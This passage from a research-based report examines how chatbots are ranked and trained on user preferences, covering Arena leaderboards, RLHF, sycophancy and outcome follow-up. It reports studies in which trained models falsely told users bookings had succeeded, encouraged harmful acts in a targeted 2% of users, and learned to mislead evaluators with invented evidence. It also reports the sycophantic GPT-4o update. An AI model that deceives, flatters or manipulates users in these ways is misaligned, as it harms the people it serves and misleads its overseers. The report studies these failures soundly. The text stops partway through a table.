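| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

Five of the 20 models that LMSYS listed moved by five places or more, while the top three kept their ranks. Claude 3 Opus gained much more from controlling for formatting than from controlling for length, presumably because its answers had little formatting rather than because they were short. Many models had nearly equal scores and shared a rank, so a modest change in score could move a model several places.

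### When a longer answer is a better answer

Users may have good reasons to prefer an answer for its length or layout. Someone descaling a coffee machine can follow seven numbered steps more easily than one dense paragraph, and a model that supplies those steps deserves credit, but style control would remove some of that credit. LMSYS acknowledges this problem and gives the example of an answer to a reasoning question that is longer because it explains each step.

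But a user may vote for three long paragraphs because they look thorough, without reading to the end. The regression gives length a single weight, whatever the reason for the vote. LMSYS wanted to run randomised trials, which could show people the same content at different lengths, but these would still measure only what people prefer. To find out whether the numbered steps are more useful, someone would have to check how many readers get their coffee machine working.

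The effect of style also varies with the task. In August 2025 Arena noticed that style had a different effect on ratings of models that search the web, and returned its search leaderboard to the ordinary Bradley-Terry formula. A single correction for all prompts will therefore correct too much on some tasks and too little on others.

*Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, by Chen, Chiang and colleagues, extends style control to emojis and emotional tone, after newer models had become more expressive. The same objection applies, since Arena concedes that a positive tone may accompany better answers. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a rival leaderboard that also uses style control.

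Correcting for an answer's position on the screen is easier to defend, because voters have no good reason to prefer one side. In May 2026, Arena found that voters in the converted chats favored the answer on the left, and it added a term to its formula to remove this bias. Whether to correct for length depends on the ranking's purpose. The uncorrected ranking better predicts which answers people will choose, while the corrected one suits a developer who plans to limit every answer to 100 words.

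### Private tests and unequal data

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) argued that the leaderboard favors large companies. It analyzed about two million votes on 243 models and found that some companies had privately tested many versions of a model and published only the best score. Meta tested 27 versions in the run-up to the release of Llama 4. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, so both sides had a stake in the dispute.

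When a company tests many versions of a model and picks the highest score, that score is inflated even if the versions are all equally good. Suppose a company submits 50 identical copies of a model and each receives 1,000 votes. By a rough calculation, the luckiest copy will score about 25 points too high. With 3,000 votes each, the error falls to about 14 points. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* estimates it at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and objects that a claimed boost of over 100 points came from a simulation with an arbitrary spread.

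With an 11-point advantage, a model would win fewer than 52% of votes against an otherwise equal one, so the advantage hardly matters to someone choosing a chatbot. It could still decide which model ranks first, because the leading models are often very close. The operators also say that the excess disappears as new votes arrive, which is right if the model stays the same. Another 3,000 votes on the winning copy would halve the excess in its combined score.

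New votes don't solve the problem if the company releases a different model from the one it tested. Meta's high-ranking entry was an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick. It may well have deserved its votes, but people who downloaded Llama 4 got a different model. LMArena said in a statement quoted by Willison (2025) that Meta should have made it clearer that the entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference", and promised to add the publicly released version.

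The second complaint was that Arena's data was shared unevenly. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of it and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, had received 29.7% combined. A company with more data can learn more about what Arena's visitors ask and like. In one experiment, the researchers raised the share of Arena data in a model's training from 0% to 70%, and its win rate on the ArenaHard test rose from 23.5% to 49.9%.

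LMArena replied that ArenaHard has 500 fixed prompts and a language model as judge, so the experiment doesn't show how much a model would gain on the live leaderboard. That is a fair objection, but the prompts come from Arena, and practice on similar ones would probably make some difference with human voters. LMArena also said that open models accounted for 40.9% of votes, not 8.8%. This disagreement is mostly about definitions, because Singh and colleagues counted fully open-source models separately from open-weight ones, and their two figures (8.9% and 29.7%) add up to nearly LMArena's total.

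### The rules in 2026

Arena has since adopted some of the critics' recommendations, but not the one they considered most important, a ban on withdrawing scores. According to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, companies may still test several versions of an unreleased model, see the results privately and withdraw a version. The rules set no fixed limit on the number of versions, whereas Singh and colleagues had suggested three at a time.

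Arena has tightened other rules. Since September 2025, it has marked a privately tested model's score as preliminary until enough new votes arrive after the model's release. A company that wants an early listing must confirm in writing that the public will get an identical model, and models must remain available for at least 30 days. Arena also publishes a list of the models it has retired. Singh and colleagues had found that 205 of the 243 models had dropped out of the comparisons, while an official list included only 47.

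Arena has also changed how it chooses models for comparison. Under the rules of LMArena (2025), models with higher scores appeared more often, which gave the leading companies more data. Under the current rules, models' chances of being chosen are "typically uniform", with some adjustments. But companies still receive the conversations from their private tests, so a company that tests more versions learns more about what Arena's visitors want.

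In July 2026 Arena also began to publish early scores for new models without waiting for people to vote. The scores come from a preference model, a program trained on millions of past votes to predict which answer people will prefer. Arena reports that the resulting ranking had a correlation above 0.98 with the one from human votes, and that the program picked the correct winner over 90% of the time when two models were more than 10 points apart. These results show that Arena's votes are predictable, but they aren't evidence that the votes are right, because a program trained on the votes of people who overrate long answers would overrate them too.

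### Agreement with experts

Chiang and colleagues had graduate students, serving as experts, rejudge a random sample of Arena's comparisons without knowing which model had written which answer. The students checked facts with a search engine and spent three to five minutes on each pair. Each comparison was between GPT-4-Turbo, then a leading model, and one of two weaker models. The researchers reported that the students agreed with users 72% to 83% of the time, which they took as a sign that the votes were of decent quality.

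The agreement figures are less impressive than they seem, because everyone preferred GPT-4-Turbo most of the time. Two people who each picked it that often without reading the answers would also agree on most pairs. The fourth row of the table shows roughly how often they would agree, ignoring ties.

| | Against Llama-2-13B | Against GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo's win rate among users | 81% | 76% |
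| Its win rate with each expert | 89% and 87% | 83% and 89% |
| Users' agreement with each expert | 73% and 78% | 74% and 83% |
| Agreement expected from luck | 75% and 73% | 67% and 71% |
| Agreement between the experts | 90% | 79% |

Users therefore agreed with the experts about which model was better overall, but their individual votes matched the experts' only slightly more often than chance. The overall agreement matters more for ranking models. But these models differed widely, and the study can't show whether users and experts would rank two closely matched models in the same order.

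The experts also gave GPT-4-Turbo a bigger lead over Llama-2-13B, 330 to 370 points compared with about 250 among users. Chiang and colleagues attribute most of the extra disagreement to users who made mistakes or overlooked factual errors. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji tested this kind of mistake by asking crowd workers, experts and language models to compare deliberately flawed answers. They reported a worrying bias in the ratings of answers with factual errors.

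Votes probably reflect accuracy better for code, which a programmer can run before voting, than for a question such as whether two medicines are safe together. Chiang and colleagues didn't report agreement by topic, so their study can't confirm this. The models they compared are also now several generations old.

Language models can't replace experts as judges of AI responses. *Style Outweighs Substance* found that the preferences of language models used as judges did not correlate with more concrete measures of performance. This doesn't show that users' votes have the same fault, but it does mean that agreement between users and a model judge is weak evidence that either is right.

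*Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) concludes that preference leaderboards measure how persuasive answers are "to typical users on typical queries". This criticism is too harsh for prompts where people can test the answer, but fair for many others. The paper is also right that a vote after one or two replies gives little evidence of how a model performs on long tasks with serious consequences.

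### Return visits and time spent

Companies can also compare models by what users do. Typically, a company gives a new version of its chatbot to a random half of its users and the old version to the rest, then measures how many in each half come back within a week or how long they stay. Suppose 100,000 people get each version, and 40% return to the old one and 42% to the new one. That difference is far too large to be due to chance, and because users were assigned at random, it was caused by the new version.

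Such an experiment has advantages over votes. It includes everyone who used the chatbot, not just those who leave a rating. It covers people's own tasks over days or weeks, and it counts a user who praises the chatbot but never opens it again as someone who left. If a new version gets more votes but fewer return visits, its appeal may have worn off after the first few answers.

Return visits are hard to interpret because users come back for different reasons. One may return because the chatbot fixed her spreadsheet and she has another to fix, a second because the fix failed, and a third because he is lonely and has got into the habit of chatting every evening, which could be good or bad for him. Each counts as one return visit. Time spent is even harder to interpret, because a better answer often ends the conversation sooner. If a new version solves in two minutes a problem that used to take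 ten, a company trying to increase time spent would reject the improvement.

In the four-week trial of friendlier chatbots, some users grew more attached to a chatbot while liking it less. The students with the Flourish app, by contrast, used it more often than the researchers had asked and seem to have benefited. Usage alone therefore doesn't show whether a chatbot is helping.

More specific user behavior can be more informative, but it is easy to score in a misleading way. In June 2026 Arena launched a leaderboard for AI agents, which carry out tasks with tools instead of only answering. It uses signals such as whether people download the files an agent makes, express disapproval or have to try again. One signal, steerability, at first measured only whether a model fixed a mistake right after the user corrected it. A model that made ten mistakes in 100 turns and fixed eight would score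 80%, while one that made two in 100 turns and fixed one would score 50%, despite making far fewer mistakes. In September 2026 Arena changed the score to also count turns without a mistake.

Return visits can mislead in the same way, by rewarding a chatbot that leaves work unfinished. And some failures don't change what users do. Someone who believes an agent's false report that it has finished a job will leave satisfied and might come back the next day. In October 2026 Arena added an index of three such failures, which it calls unauthorized actions, false attribution and deceptive completion. A company running its own experiment could do something similar by checking a random sample of tasks from each version to see whether the spreadsheet, code or booking was correct.

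## Training AI models on user preference

Companies use people's votes both to rank AI models and to train them. If voters overrate flattering answers, a leaderboard based on their votes is misleading, and models trained on those votes become more flattering. How much harm the training does depends on what the votes mostly reward, who casts them and what else the company trains on.

### From votes to scores

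A language model first learns to predict text by training on a huge collection of writing. The developer then usually trains it to imitate good example answers. The next stage, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), uses people's preferences. The model writes two answers to the same prompt, and a person picks the better one. People can't vote on every answer the model writes during training, so the developer trains a preference model, like the one behind Arena's early scores, to predict their votes.

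The preference model reads a prompt with an answer and gives the answer a score. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, describe the usual method, which is the Bradley-Terry formula from the leaderboards applied to single answers instead of whole models:

chance that people prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + *e*^−(*r*A − *r*B)),

where *r*A and *r*B are the two scores. To train the preference model, a computer compares its predictions with real votes and adjusts it to make a number called the loss as small as possible:

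loss for one vote = −ln(predicted chance of the answer that the person chose).

If the two answers have equal scores, the predicted chance is 50% and the loss is 0.69. If the chosen answer scores two points higher than the other, the chance is 88% and the loss is 0.13. If it scores two points lower, the chance is 12% and the loss is 2.13, so confident mistakes produce the largest losses.

Suppose 100 people compare a flattering reply about a quarrel with a frank one, and 60 choose the flattering one. The preference model's average loss is lowest when the model predicts a 60% chance that a person will choose the flattering reply, which requires that reply to score ln(60/40), or about 0.41 points, higher than the frank one. This gap reflects how many people preferred the flattering reply but not why.

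A thumbs-up rates a single answer rather than comparing two, so the loss is slightly different. The program predicts the chance *p* that an answer will get a thumbs-up, and the loss is −ln(*p*) if the answer got one and −ln(1 − *p*) if it didn't.

### From scores to behavior

The simplest way to use the scores is best-of-*N* selection, in which the model writes *N* answers and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. Reinforcement learning goes further and changes the model itself. The model writes answers, the preference model scores them, and a computer adjusts the model so that it becomes more likely to write high-scoring answers. Developers usually add a penalty for moving too far from the original model. Shapira and colleagues give the ideal result of this process:

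new chance of an answer ∝ old chance × *e*^(*βr*).

Here *r* is the answer's score and *β* is the strength of the training. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", and the chances are scaled to add up to 100%.

Suppose the model originally gave the flattering and the frank reply equally often. With *β* = 1, it gives the flattering one 60% of the time, which matches the share of people who preferred it. This rises to 88% with *β* = 5 and 98% with *β* = 10. Strong training can therefore make the model almost always give the reply that a narrow majority preferred, and the 40 people who preferred the frank reply would hardly ever get one.

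### Annotators, users and other sources of feedback

Paid annotators following written guidelines have traditionally supplied the votes in RLHF. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Meta, argues that annotators' judgments may not match what ordinary users want. User feedback is also free, and companies receive far more of it than they could pay annotators to produce.

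An annotator has less of a personal stake in the answer than the user who asked the question. Someone paid to compare two replies about a stranger's quarrel has little reason to want the stranger to be in the right. Shapira and colleagues suspect, but haven't tested, that training produces more sycophancy when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers, because people favor answers that match their own beliefs.

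*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll et al., 2024) points out that a user's messages contain clues about that user, whereas a model usually has no information about the annotator who will judge its answer. Training on annotators' ratings can therefore only reward what works on annotators in general, while training on users' ratings can reward a model for treating different users differently. The model could learn to explain things more simply to a beginner, or to flatter the people who respond to flattery.

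By 2026, human preference was one of several sources of feedback. Developers also have AI models judge answers against written principles such as Claude's Constitution. For tasks with a checkable result, they can instead reward a model for writing a program that passes its tests or a proof that a proof checker accepts. Sharma and colleagues write that training now often includes material generated from such principles, but that human feedback still plays a central role. It probably matters most for advice, tone and emotional support, where the right answer can't be checked automatically.

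### When the best-rated answer is worse

A hypothetical example shows when choosing answers by a flawed rating helps or hurts people. Suppose each answer has a quality *H* and an amount of flattery *B*, which vary independently, each following a bell curve. Users reward both equally, so the rating is *R* = *H* + *B*. Flattery does harm, so the real benefit is *V* = *H* − 2*B*. The model writes 16 answers and the developer keeps the one with the highest rating.

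If quality has a standard deviation of 1 and flattery 0.5, the rating has a standard deviation of √(1² + 0.5²), or about 1.12. The highest of 16 random draws from a bell curve is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, so the highest-rated of 16 answers has a rating that is on average 1.77 × 1.12, or about 1.97, above the mean.

That excess comes from quality and flattery in proportion to their variances, which are 1 and 0.25, so 80% of it is quality and 20% is flattery. Compared with the average, the winner is 1.58 higher in quality, 0.39 higher in flattery and 0.79 higher in real benefit.

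If the answers differ less in quality, with a standard deviation of 0.5, and everything else stays the same, quality and flattery contribute equally to the winner's rating.

| Best-rated of 16 answers, compared with the average answer | Quality varies more than flattery | Quality and flattery vary equally |
|---|---|---|
| Rating | +1.97 | +1.25 |
| Quality | +1.58 | +0.62 |
| Flattery | +0.39 | +0.62 |
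| Real benefit | +0.79 | −0.62 |

Users like flattery as much as before, and it does as much harm. But because the answers differ less in quality, an answer wins more often by being flattering. In this example, selection does harm whenever the variance of quality is less than twice the variance of flattery, that is, when the standard deviation of quality is below about 0.71.

Quality differences between a model's answers could shrink as the model improves. If a weak model writes 16 answers to a medical question, some will be wrong, and users who notice will mark them down. Once a model gets the facts right every time, its answers may differ mainly in tone. Ratings that were good enough to train an early model might therefore make a later one worse, even if users haven't changed. The same could happen with questions where users can't tell good advice from bad.

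Ratings go up in both cases, so the developer could not tell from them whether users benefit. Choosing the best-rated answer from a larger set makes the effect larger in both cases. The best-rated of 64 answers has a benefit of about +1.05 in the first case and −0.83 in the second.

Shapira and colleagues prove a similar result without assuming such tidy curves, which real answers don't follow. Gentle training makes a behavior more common if answers that show it score higher on average than answers that don't. Strong training depends more on the very highest scores, so a few flattering answers with exceptionally high scores can make flattery more common even if most flattering answers score badly.

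They also measured how often real preference models favor agreement. They took factual quiz questions, added a mistaken suggestion from the user, and had a model write 64 answers that went along with the mistake and 64 that corrected it. Publicly available preference models scored the agreeing answers higher on average for roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts. Best-of-*N* selection made agreement with the mistake more common on these prompts and less common on the others.

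So preference models can reward correction as well as agreement, and they did on most of these prompts. However, the answers were written to specification, and raters should find questions with a known answer easier to judge than a quarrel.

Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the score of any answer that agrees with a false belief. In the earlier quarrel example, taking 0.41 points off the flattering reply would keep its share at 50% however strong the training was. The penalty is the smallest change that stops training from increasing such agreement, but they haven't tested whether it preserves the other benefits of training. Applying the penalty also requires a program that can reliably detect agreement, which is hard when a reply endorses a belief by leaving something out.

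### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI said that training on users' thumbs-ups probably contributed to making GPT-4o more sycophantic in an update released on 24 and 25 April 2025. At the time, about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

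OpenAI had noticed a problem by Sunday 27 April. That night it changed the model's standing instructions in ChatGPT, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, such as whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users. The update added a signal based on thumbs-ups and thumbs-downs, and changed how the model used memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

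Suppose, for example, that a flattering reply scores one point lower than a frank one on the main signal but two points higher on the thumbs signal. If the main signal has 80% of the weight and the thumbs signal 20%, the flattering reply's combined score is 0.4 points lower. With weights of 60% and 40%, it is 0.2 points higher, and training starts to favor the flattering reply.

OpenAI had tested the update in several ways before release. Its offline evaluations, which run a model on fixed sets of prompts, generally looked good, but none of those it used for release decisions tracked sycophancy. It also gave the new version to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Such user tests count thumbs-ups, preferences between two answers and usage, so if users reward flattery through the new training signal, they will probably reward it in the test too.

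The only warning came from OpenAI's expert testers, who spend time talking to each new model. Some said this model's behavior felt slightly off, and some were worried about its tone and style, though none explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI relied on the favorable data from users instead of these impressions, and later called this the wrong decision.

This is OpenAI's own account, and it doesn't show how much of the problem came from the thumbs signal. An earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, gave the simpler explanation that OpenAI had focused too much on short-term feedback. It also described learning from thumbs-ups as a normal part of training, whereas the later post said the signal was added in this update. Both may be true if OpenAI had previously used the thumbs data differently.

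OpenAI said it would treat problems with a model's personality as a reason to block a release, even when user tests looked good, and that it was adding tests for sycophancy to its release process. It promised to give testers' impressions more weight and to let some users try new models early. It also planned to put more weight on users' long-term satisfaction. It did not promise in either post to stop training on thumbs-ups.

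### Training on simulated users

Five months before the GPT-4o update, Williams and colleagues showed in simulations that training on user feedback could produce worse behavior than flattery. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had trained to behave safely. Other language models played the users and rated its replies, and the researchers trained the model on those ratings over several rounds.

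In one setting, users asked the model to book a ticket, but the booking tool failed. The users couldn't see the failure and gave poor ratings if the model mentioned it. After training, the model often told them the booking had succeeded. In another setting, users told a chatbot therapist that they wanted to do something harmful, such as taking drugs. They gave good ratings to replies that supported them, and the model learned to encourage the harmful behavior.

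The researchers had designed the users to reward bad behavior, so this result may seem unsurprising. In the therapy setting, they also ran a version in which only 2% of users did so and the rest rewarded good advice. The trained model encouraged harmful behavior in that 2% and behaved properly with nearly everybody else.

Training would reward this because it raises the average rating. Suppose the 2% rate encouragement +1 and good advice −1, and the other users do the opposite. A model that gives everyone good advice would average 0.96, while one that encourages the 2% and gives everyone else good advice would average 1.00. The developer would see a slight improvement in ratings, all of it from the users the model was harming.

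Standard tests would probably not have revealed the problem. When such users made up 2% of the users in training, the model scored about the same as the original on benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity. The researchers tried to prevent the behavior by having another AI model remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often helped, but in the booking setting the model switched from falsely confirming bookings to talking users out of the trip. When the researchers mixed in ordinary safety training instead, the therapy model's benchmark scores improved, but much of its harmful behavior remained.

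The experiment can't show how many real users would reward such replies. The researchers also made the 2% easy to recognise by including personal traits, such as gullibility, in the prompts, although they report that the result held without them. The experiment does show that a model can learn to treat a small group of users badly if those users rate the bad treatment highly and can be identified from their messages.

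### Training on real users' hearts

Han and colleagues later trained a model on real users' reactions, and the side effects were much milder. Users of Meta's chatbot can mark a reply with a heart, and the researchers trained a program on a million examples to predict which replies would get one. They then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on scores for helpfulness, safety and predicted hearts, giving the hearts a different weight in each version, and randomly assigned users to one of them.

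| | No weight on hearts | Weight of 0.1 | Weight of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in the rate of hearts | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Change in helpfulness score | – | −4% | −16% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Users give hearts to about one reply in a thousand, so the 28% increase is a rise from about 100 to 128 hearts per 100,000 replies. The model's tone became more cheerful and it used more exclamation marks, but the length of its replies hardly changed. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship.

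People often leave a heart when they end a pleasant conversation, so replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to have one. The users were probably responding to the whole conversation, and the goodbye was just the last message. But the program that predicted hearts didn't distinguish between the two, so training rewarded the model for saying goodbye. The version with the most weight on hearts sometimes said goodbye turn after turn to users who hadn't asked to leave. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions.

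Before this training, predicted hearts had seemed to be an excellent measure. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the average prediction had a correlation of .95 with the change in real hearts. Users who gave hearts on their first day were also somewhat more likely to be active a week or two later. But none of those versions had been trained to get hearts. A measure can work well for comparing models and still become misleading once developers train on it, because training also produces behaviors that raise the measure but were rare before.

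The helpfulness score came from a preference model trained on annotators' choices, so its 16% drop shows that users and annotators disagreed. Han and colleagues didn't measure what happened to users afterwards, so the drop doesn't show whether they were worse off. The hearts also conflicted with safety because users seldom give one to a refusal, so the predictions sometimes penalised the model for correctly refusing requests. The researchers relied on the separate safety score to counteract this.

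### Learning to convince evaluators

Paid evaluators may not share a user's wish for flattery, but a persuasive wrong answer can still mislead them. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training makes models more likely to mislead evaluators. One model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice, and another wrote computer programs. The researchers trained both with RLHF, in one case using a preference model built from Chatbot Arena votes, and had people judge answers from before and after training.

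The evaluators had three minutes for each question, or ten for each program, and earned more if they judged correctly. Training the models raised the share of answers the evaluators approved by 6 to 14 percentage points, depending on the task and the preference model, but hardly made the answers more accurate. The share of wrong answers that the evaluators approved rose by about 24 points for the story questions and 18 for the programs. The models had become better at defending wrong answers, for example by inventing supporting evidence, and at writing faulty programs that passed the evaluators' simple tests.

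Later work casts serious doubt on how far this result applies to ordinary training. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the original code and found that the model had received only the beginning of each story. In their full account on ICLR Blogposts, they estimate that 86% to 88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The preference model was given none of the story, so it could reward an argument for sounding right but couldn't check it against the text.

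The critics reran the version with Arena votes, giving both programs the full story and using a newer Llama model that reasoned step by step. This time, training raised the share of correct answers from 49% to 72%. When they shortened the stories again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it didn't fall as the preference model's scores rose. The missing text therefore explains why the model couldn't learn to answer correctly, but it may not fully explain the original result.

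Chandna and colleagues reran only one of the three experiments and didn't repeat the part with human evaluators. But they found that about a third of the problem descriptions in the programming experiment had been cut off. Wen and colleagues told them that the limited information was deliberate. The critics don't dispute the general danger, and Carroll also worked on the simulations with user feedback.

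Together, the two results suggest that training rewards persuasion when the model can't find the right answer and the scorer can't check it. When the full story was available, being right was an easier way to get a high score. A chatbot advising someone about a quarrel is closer to the first situation, because both the chatbot and anyone rating its advice have heard only one side.

### A preference model for Claude

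Sharma and colleagues call a conversation disempowering if it could distort the user's beliefs, values or actions. Claude.ai users gave such conversations more thumbs-ups than average. If Anthropic's preference models also gave disempowering replies higher scores, training would make those replies more common. The researchers tested whether one of these models did so.

The researchers had Claude Opus 4.5 invent 3,600 conversations in which a disempowering reply was possible, such as one where the user asks to be told what to do. They kept the 360 most likely to produce such replies. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then wrote 32 replies to each, and Opus 4.5 judged which ones were disempowering.

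The researchers used a preference model, trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless answers, to pick the best reply from sets of 1 to 32 replies (best-of-*N* selection). If the model tended to score disempowering replies higher, their share of the selected replies should have risen as the sets grew. That share neither clearly rose nor clearly fell. For comparison, the researchers also simulated one selector that always picked a disempowering reply when it could and another that always avoided them.

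This qualifies the thumbs-up finding in two ways. Each user rated only their own conversation, whereas the preference model compared replies to the same message, which is the comparison that matters in training. Anthropic had also trained the preference model to reward honesty and harmlessness as well as helpfulness, so it didn't automatically reward replies that users approved of.

But the flat average may hide opposite effects on different prompts, like those that Shapira and colleagues found. In one conversation, a user with a deadline, who hadn't eaten all day, asked Claude to "just decide for me". The preference model gave a score of 0.84 to a reply that told the user to eat immediately and then work for 45 minutes. It gave −0.14 to a reply with much the same advice that left the decision to the user. The grader called the first reply disempowering, but many people would consider it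 the better answer for someone too tired and hungry to think, so the preference model's higher score for it is not obviously a mistake.

The grader also classified some replies inconsistently for no apparent reason, which could hide a real effect. The prompts were invented and chosen to be difficult, so the results don't show what happens in typical conversations. Full training can change a model's behavior more than picking the best of 32 replies does.

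The result is therefore only partly reassuring about one preference model. If a preference model is neutral toward disempowering replies, a model that already gives them would keep doing so. A developer who wants fewer of these replies would need another training signal that penalizes them.

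## Combining user ratings with expert review and follow-up

A developer can learn more from user ratings by combining them with expert review and with follow-up questions asked once users know how things turned out. Each reveals problems that the others miss. The hard part is deciding what to do when they conflict, because the experts aren't always right.

### The procedure

Suppose a company has a chatbot that gives personal advice and is thinking of releasing a warmer version. It could plan its evaluation in this order:

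1. Name the decision. "Is the chatbot good?" is too vague to test. "Should the warmer version replace the current one?" calls for randomly assigning users to the two versions, while "Which replies should we fix first?" calls for a collection of bad replies.
2. Choose the best-placed judge for each quality. Users can say whether they felt understood, and experts can say whether medical or financial advice was safe. Whether the advice did any good depends on what happened afterwards.
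3. Ask specific questions. "Did it ask for your partner's side?" is easier to answer accurately than "How helpful was it?"
4. Ask again when the consequences are known, which might be the next day for a recipe, a month later for a quarrel and a year later for a change of career.
5. Have experts review a random sample of conversations, including ones that users rated highly.
6. Write down what to do if the measures disagree.

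The company should settle all six points before it collects any data. Otherwise, it can easily favor whichever measure supports the version it already wants to release.

### Checking conversations that users liked

Most of an AI's harmful advice may be in conversations that nobody complained about, but companies tend to look into complaints first. In a hypothetical audit of 10,000 conversations rated by users, experts check a random 200 with a thumbs-up and a random 200 with a thumbs-down for harmful advice, without seeing the ratings.

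| | Thumbs-up | Thumbs-down |
|---|---|---|
| Rated conversations | 9,000 | 1,000 |
| Harmful conversations in a sample of 200 | 8 (4%) | 20 (10%) |
| Estimated harmful conversations in the whole group | 360 | 100 |
| Approximate 95% range for that estimate | 180 to 690 | 65 to 150 |

If the company reviewed only the conversations that got a thumbs-down, it would miss 360 of about 460 harmful conversations, or 78%. Thumbs-down conversations are two and a half times as likely to be harmful as thumbs-up ones, but nine times as many conversations got a thumbs-up, so most of the harmful ones are in that group.

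Because the samples are small, the true share missed could be anywhere from about 62% to 89%. Most of the uncertainty about the total comes from the thumbs-up group, where each sampled conversation represents 45 others, compared with five in the thumbs-down group. If the experts have time for only 400 conversations, reading 340 with a thumbs-up and 60 with a thumbs-down would cut the margin of error for the total by almost a fifth. But to find bad replies to fix, they should still start with the thumbs-down conversations, where they would find more harmful advice per hour of reading.

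Experts' mistakes can also distort the estimate. Suppose they wrongly flag 3% of harmless conversations and overlook 20% of harmful ones. The true rates behind their 4% and 10% would then be about 1.3% and 9.1%, and the share missed would be 56% instead of 78%. When harm is rare, false alarms can outnumber real cases, so a second expert should read every flagged conversation, which in this audit means only 28 extra readings. The second expert should also read some of the unflagged conversations to see how many harmful ones the first expert overlooked.

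A random sample is likely to miss very rare harm. If one conversation in 1,000 is severely harmful, a sample of 200 has an 82% chance of containing none. The company would have to search for such cases, perhaps by having a language model flag suspicious conversations for experts to read. The model may miss replies that dismiss a user's feelings, however. The company would also need a separate sample of unrated conversations, which are usually the great majority.

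### Asking again about the user's life

Psychotherapists use a well-studied form of follow-up called routine outcome monitoring, or progress feedback. Clients regularly fill in a short questionnaire about their symptoms, often at every session, and the therapist sees the results. Some systems also compare a client's scores with the usual progress of earlier clients and alert the therapist if the client is doing much worse than expected. The questions are about the client's condition, so a client can report sleeping badly without criticising the therapist.

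Therapists are poor at predicting which clients will get worse. *Using Progress Feedback to Enhance Treatment Outcomes* (de Jong, Douglas and colleagues, 2024) describes a study in which Hannan and colleagues asked therapists to identify the clients likely to deteriorate. The therapists picked 3 of 550 clients, but 40 deteriorated, so they missed at least 37. Hannan's paper, *A lab test and algorithms for identifying clients at risk* (2005), reports that rules based on a questionnaire had identified 85% of the clients who deteriorated by the time of their third session, and all of them by the end of therapy. Those percentages don't show how many false alarms the rules gave, and a rule that flagged every client would also have identified everyone who deteriorated.

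Therapists often fail to record that a client has got worse. In *Do we Know When our Clients Get Worse?*, Hatfield, McCullough and colleagues (2010) looked at 70 clients of a university counseling center whose questionnaire scores were at least 14 points worse than at their first session, the smallest change that counts as reliable. The therapists noted a deterioration in only 15 cases, and in two they recorded an improvement. Even when scores had worsened by 30 points or more from one session to the next, therapists noted it in only 13 of 41 cases. They may have noticed more than they wrote down, and a bad score might reflect only a temporary low mood. But when Hatfield and colleagues asked 36 other therapists how they know that a client has got worse, only four mentioned a rating scale.

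Giving therapists this information helps clients a little. The largest meta-analysis that de Jong and colleagues review covers 58 studies (49 randomised trials and nine studies of ordinary practice, according to Barkham, de Jong and colleagues). It found a standardised difference in symptoms of 0.15, so a client whose therapist received feedback would do better than one whose therapist didn't about 54% of the time. Clients whose therapists received feedback also had about 16% lower odds of dropping out. For clients who were doing worse than expected, the difference in symptoms was 0.17, but other meta-analyses found differences as high as 0.53.

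Even these small benefits are uncertain. Most of the studies used the same questionnaire to provide feedback and to measure the outcome, so clients who knew their therapist was watching the scores may have reported more progress than they had made. But some therapists ignored the feedback, which would make it look less useful than it could be.

An alert seems to help more when the therapist also gets guidance on how to respond. With such guidance, the difference for clients who were doing badly was between 0.35 and 0.49. Some recent studies found no benefit from alerts alone, and *The Use of Routine Outcome Monitoring in Clinical Supervision* stresses that clinicians have to be able to interpret the feedback and use it in their decisions. A company that asks users how they are a month later therefore needs someone with the authority to change the chatbot if many of them are worse off.

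The company should put its follow-up questions to a random sample of users, whatever rating they first gave. It will learn more by asking "Have you spoken to your partner since?" than by asking whether the chatbot was helpful, which mostly repeats the first rating. It also needs a comparison group, such as users of the current version, because many quarrels end within a month anyway.

### Judging advice with hindsight

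A developer can also train a model on ratings that people give after they learn the consequences. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tried this in *RLHS*, mainly with a chatbot that helps people shop. A customer might need a television with 8K resolution, but only the chatbot could see which models had it. The researchers trained one version on ratings given right after the conversation and another on ratings given after the rater had learned something about how the purchase turned out. In training, a larger language model played the customer and the rater and simulated the outcomes.

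The researchers then tested both versions on 200 real people, who rated the chatbot before and after learning whether the product they had chosen met their requirement. They could then keep or return the product.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
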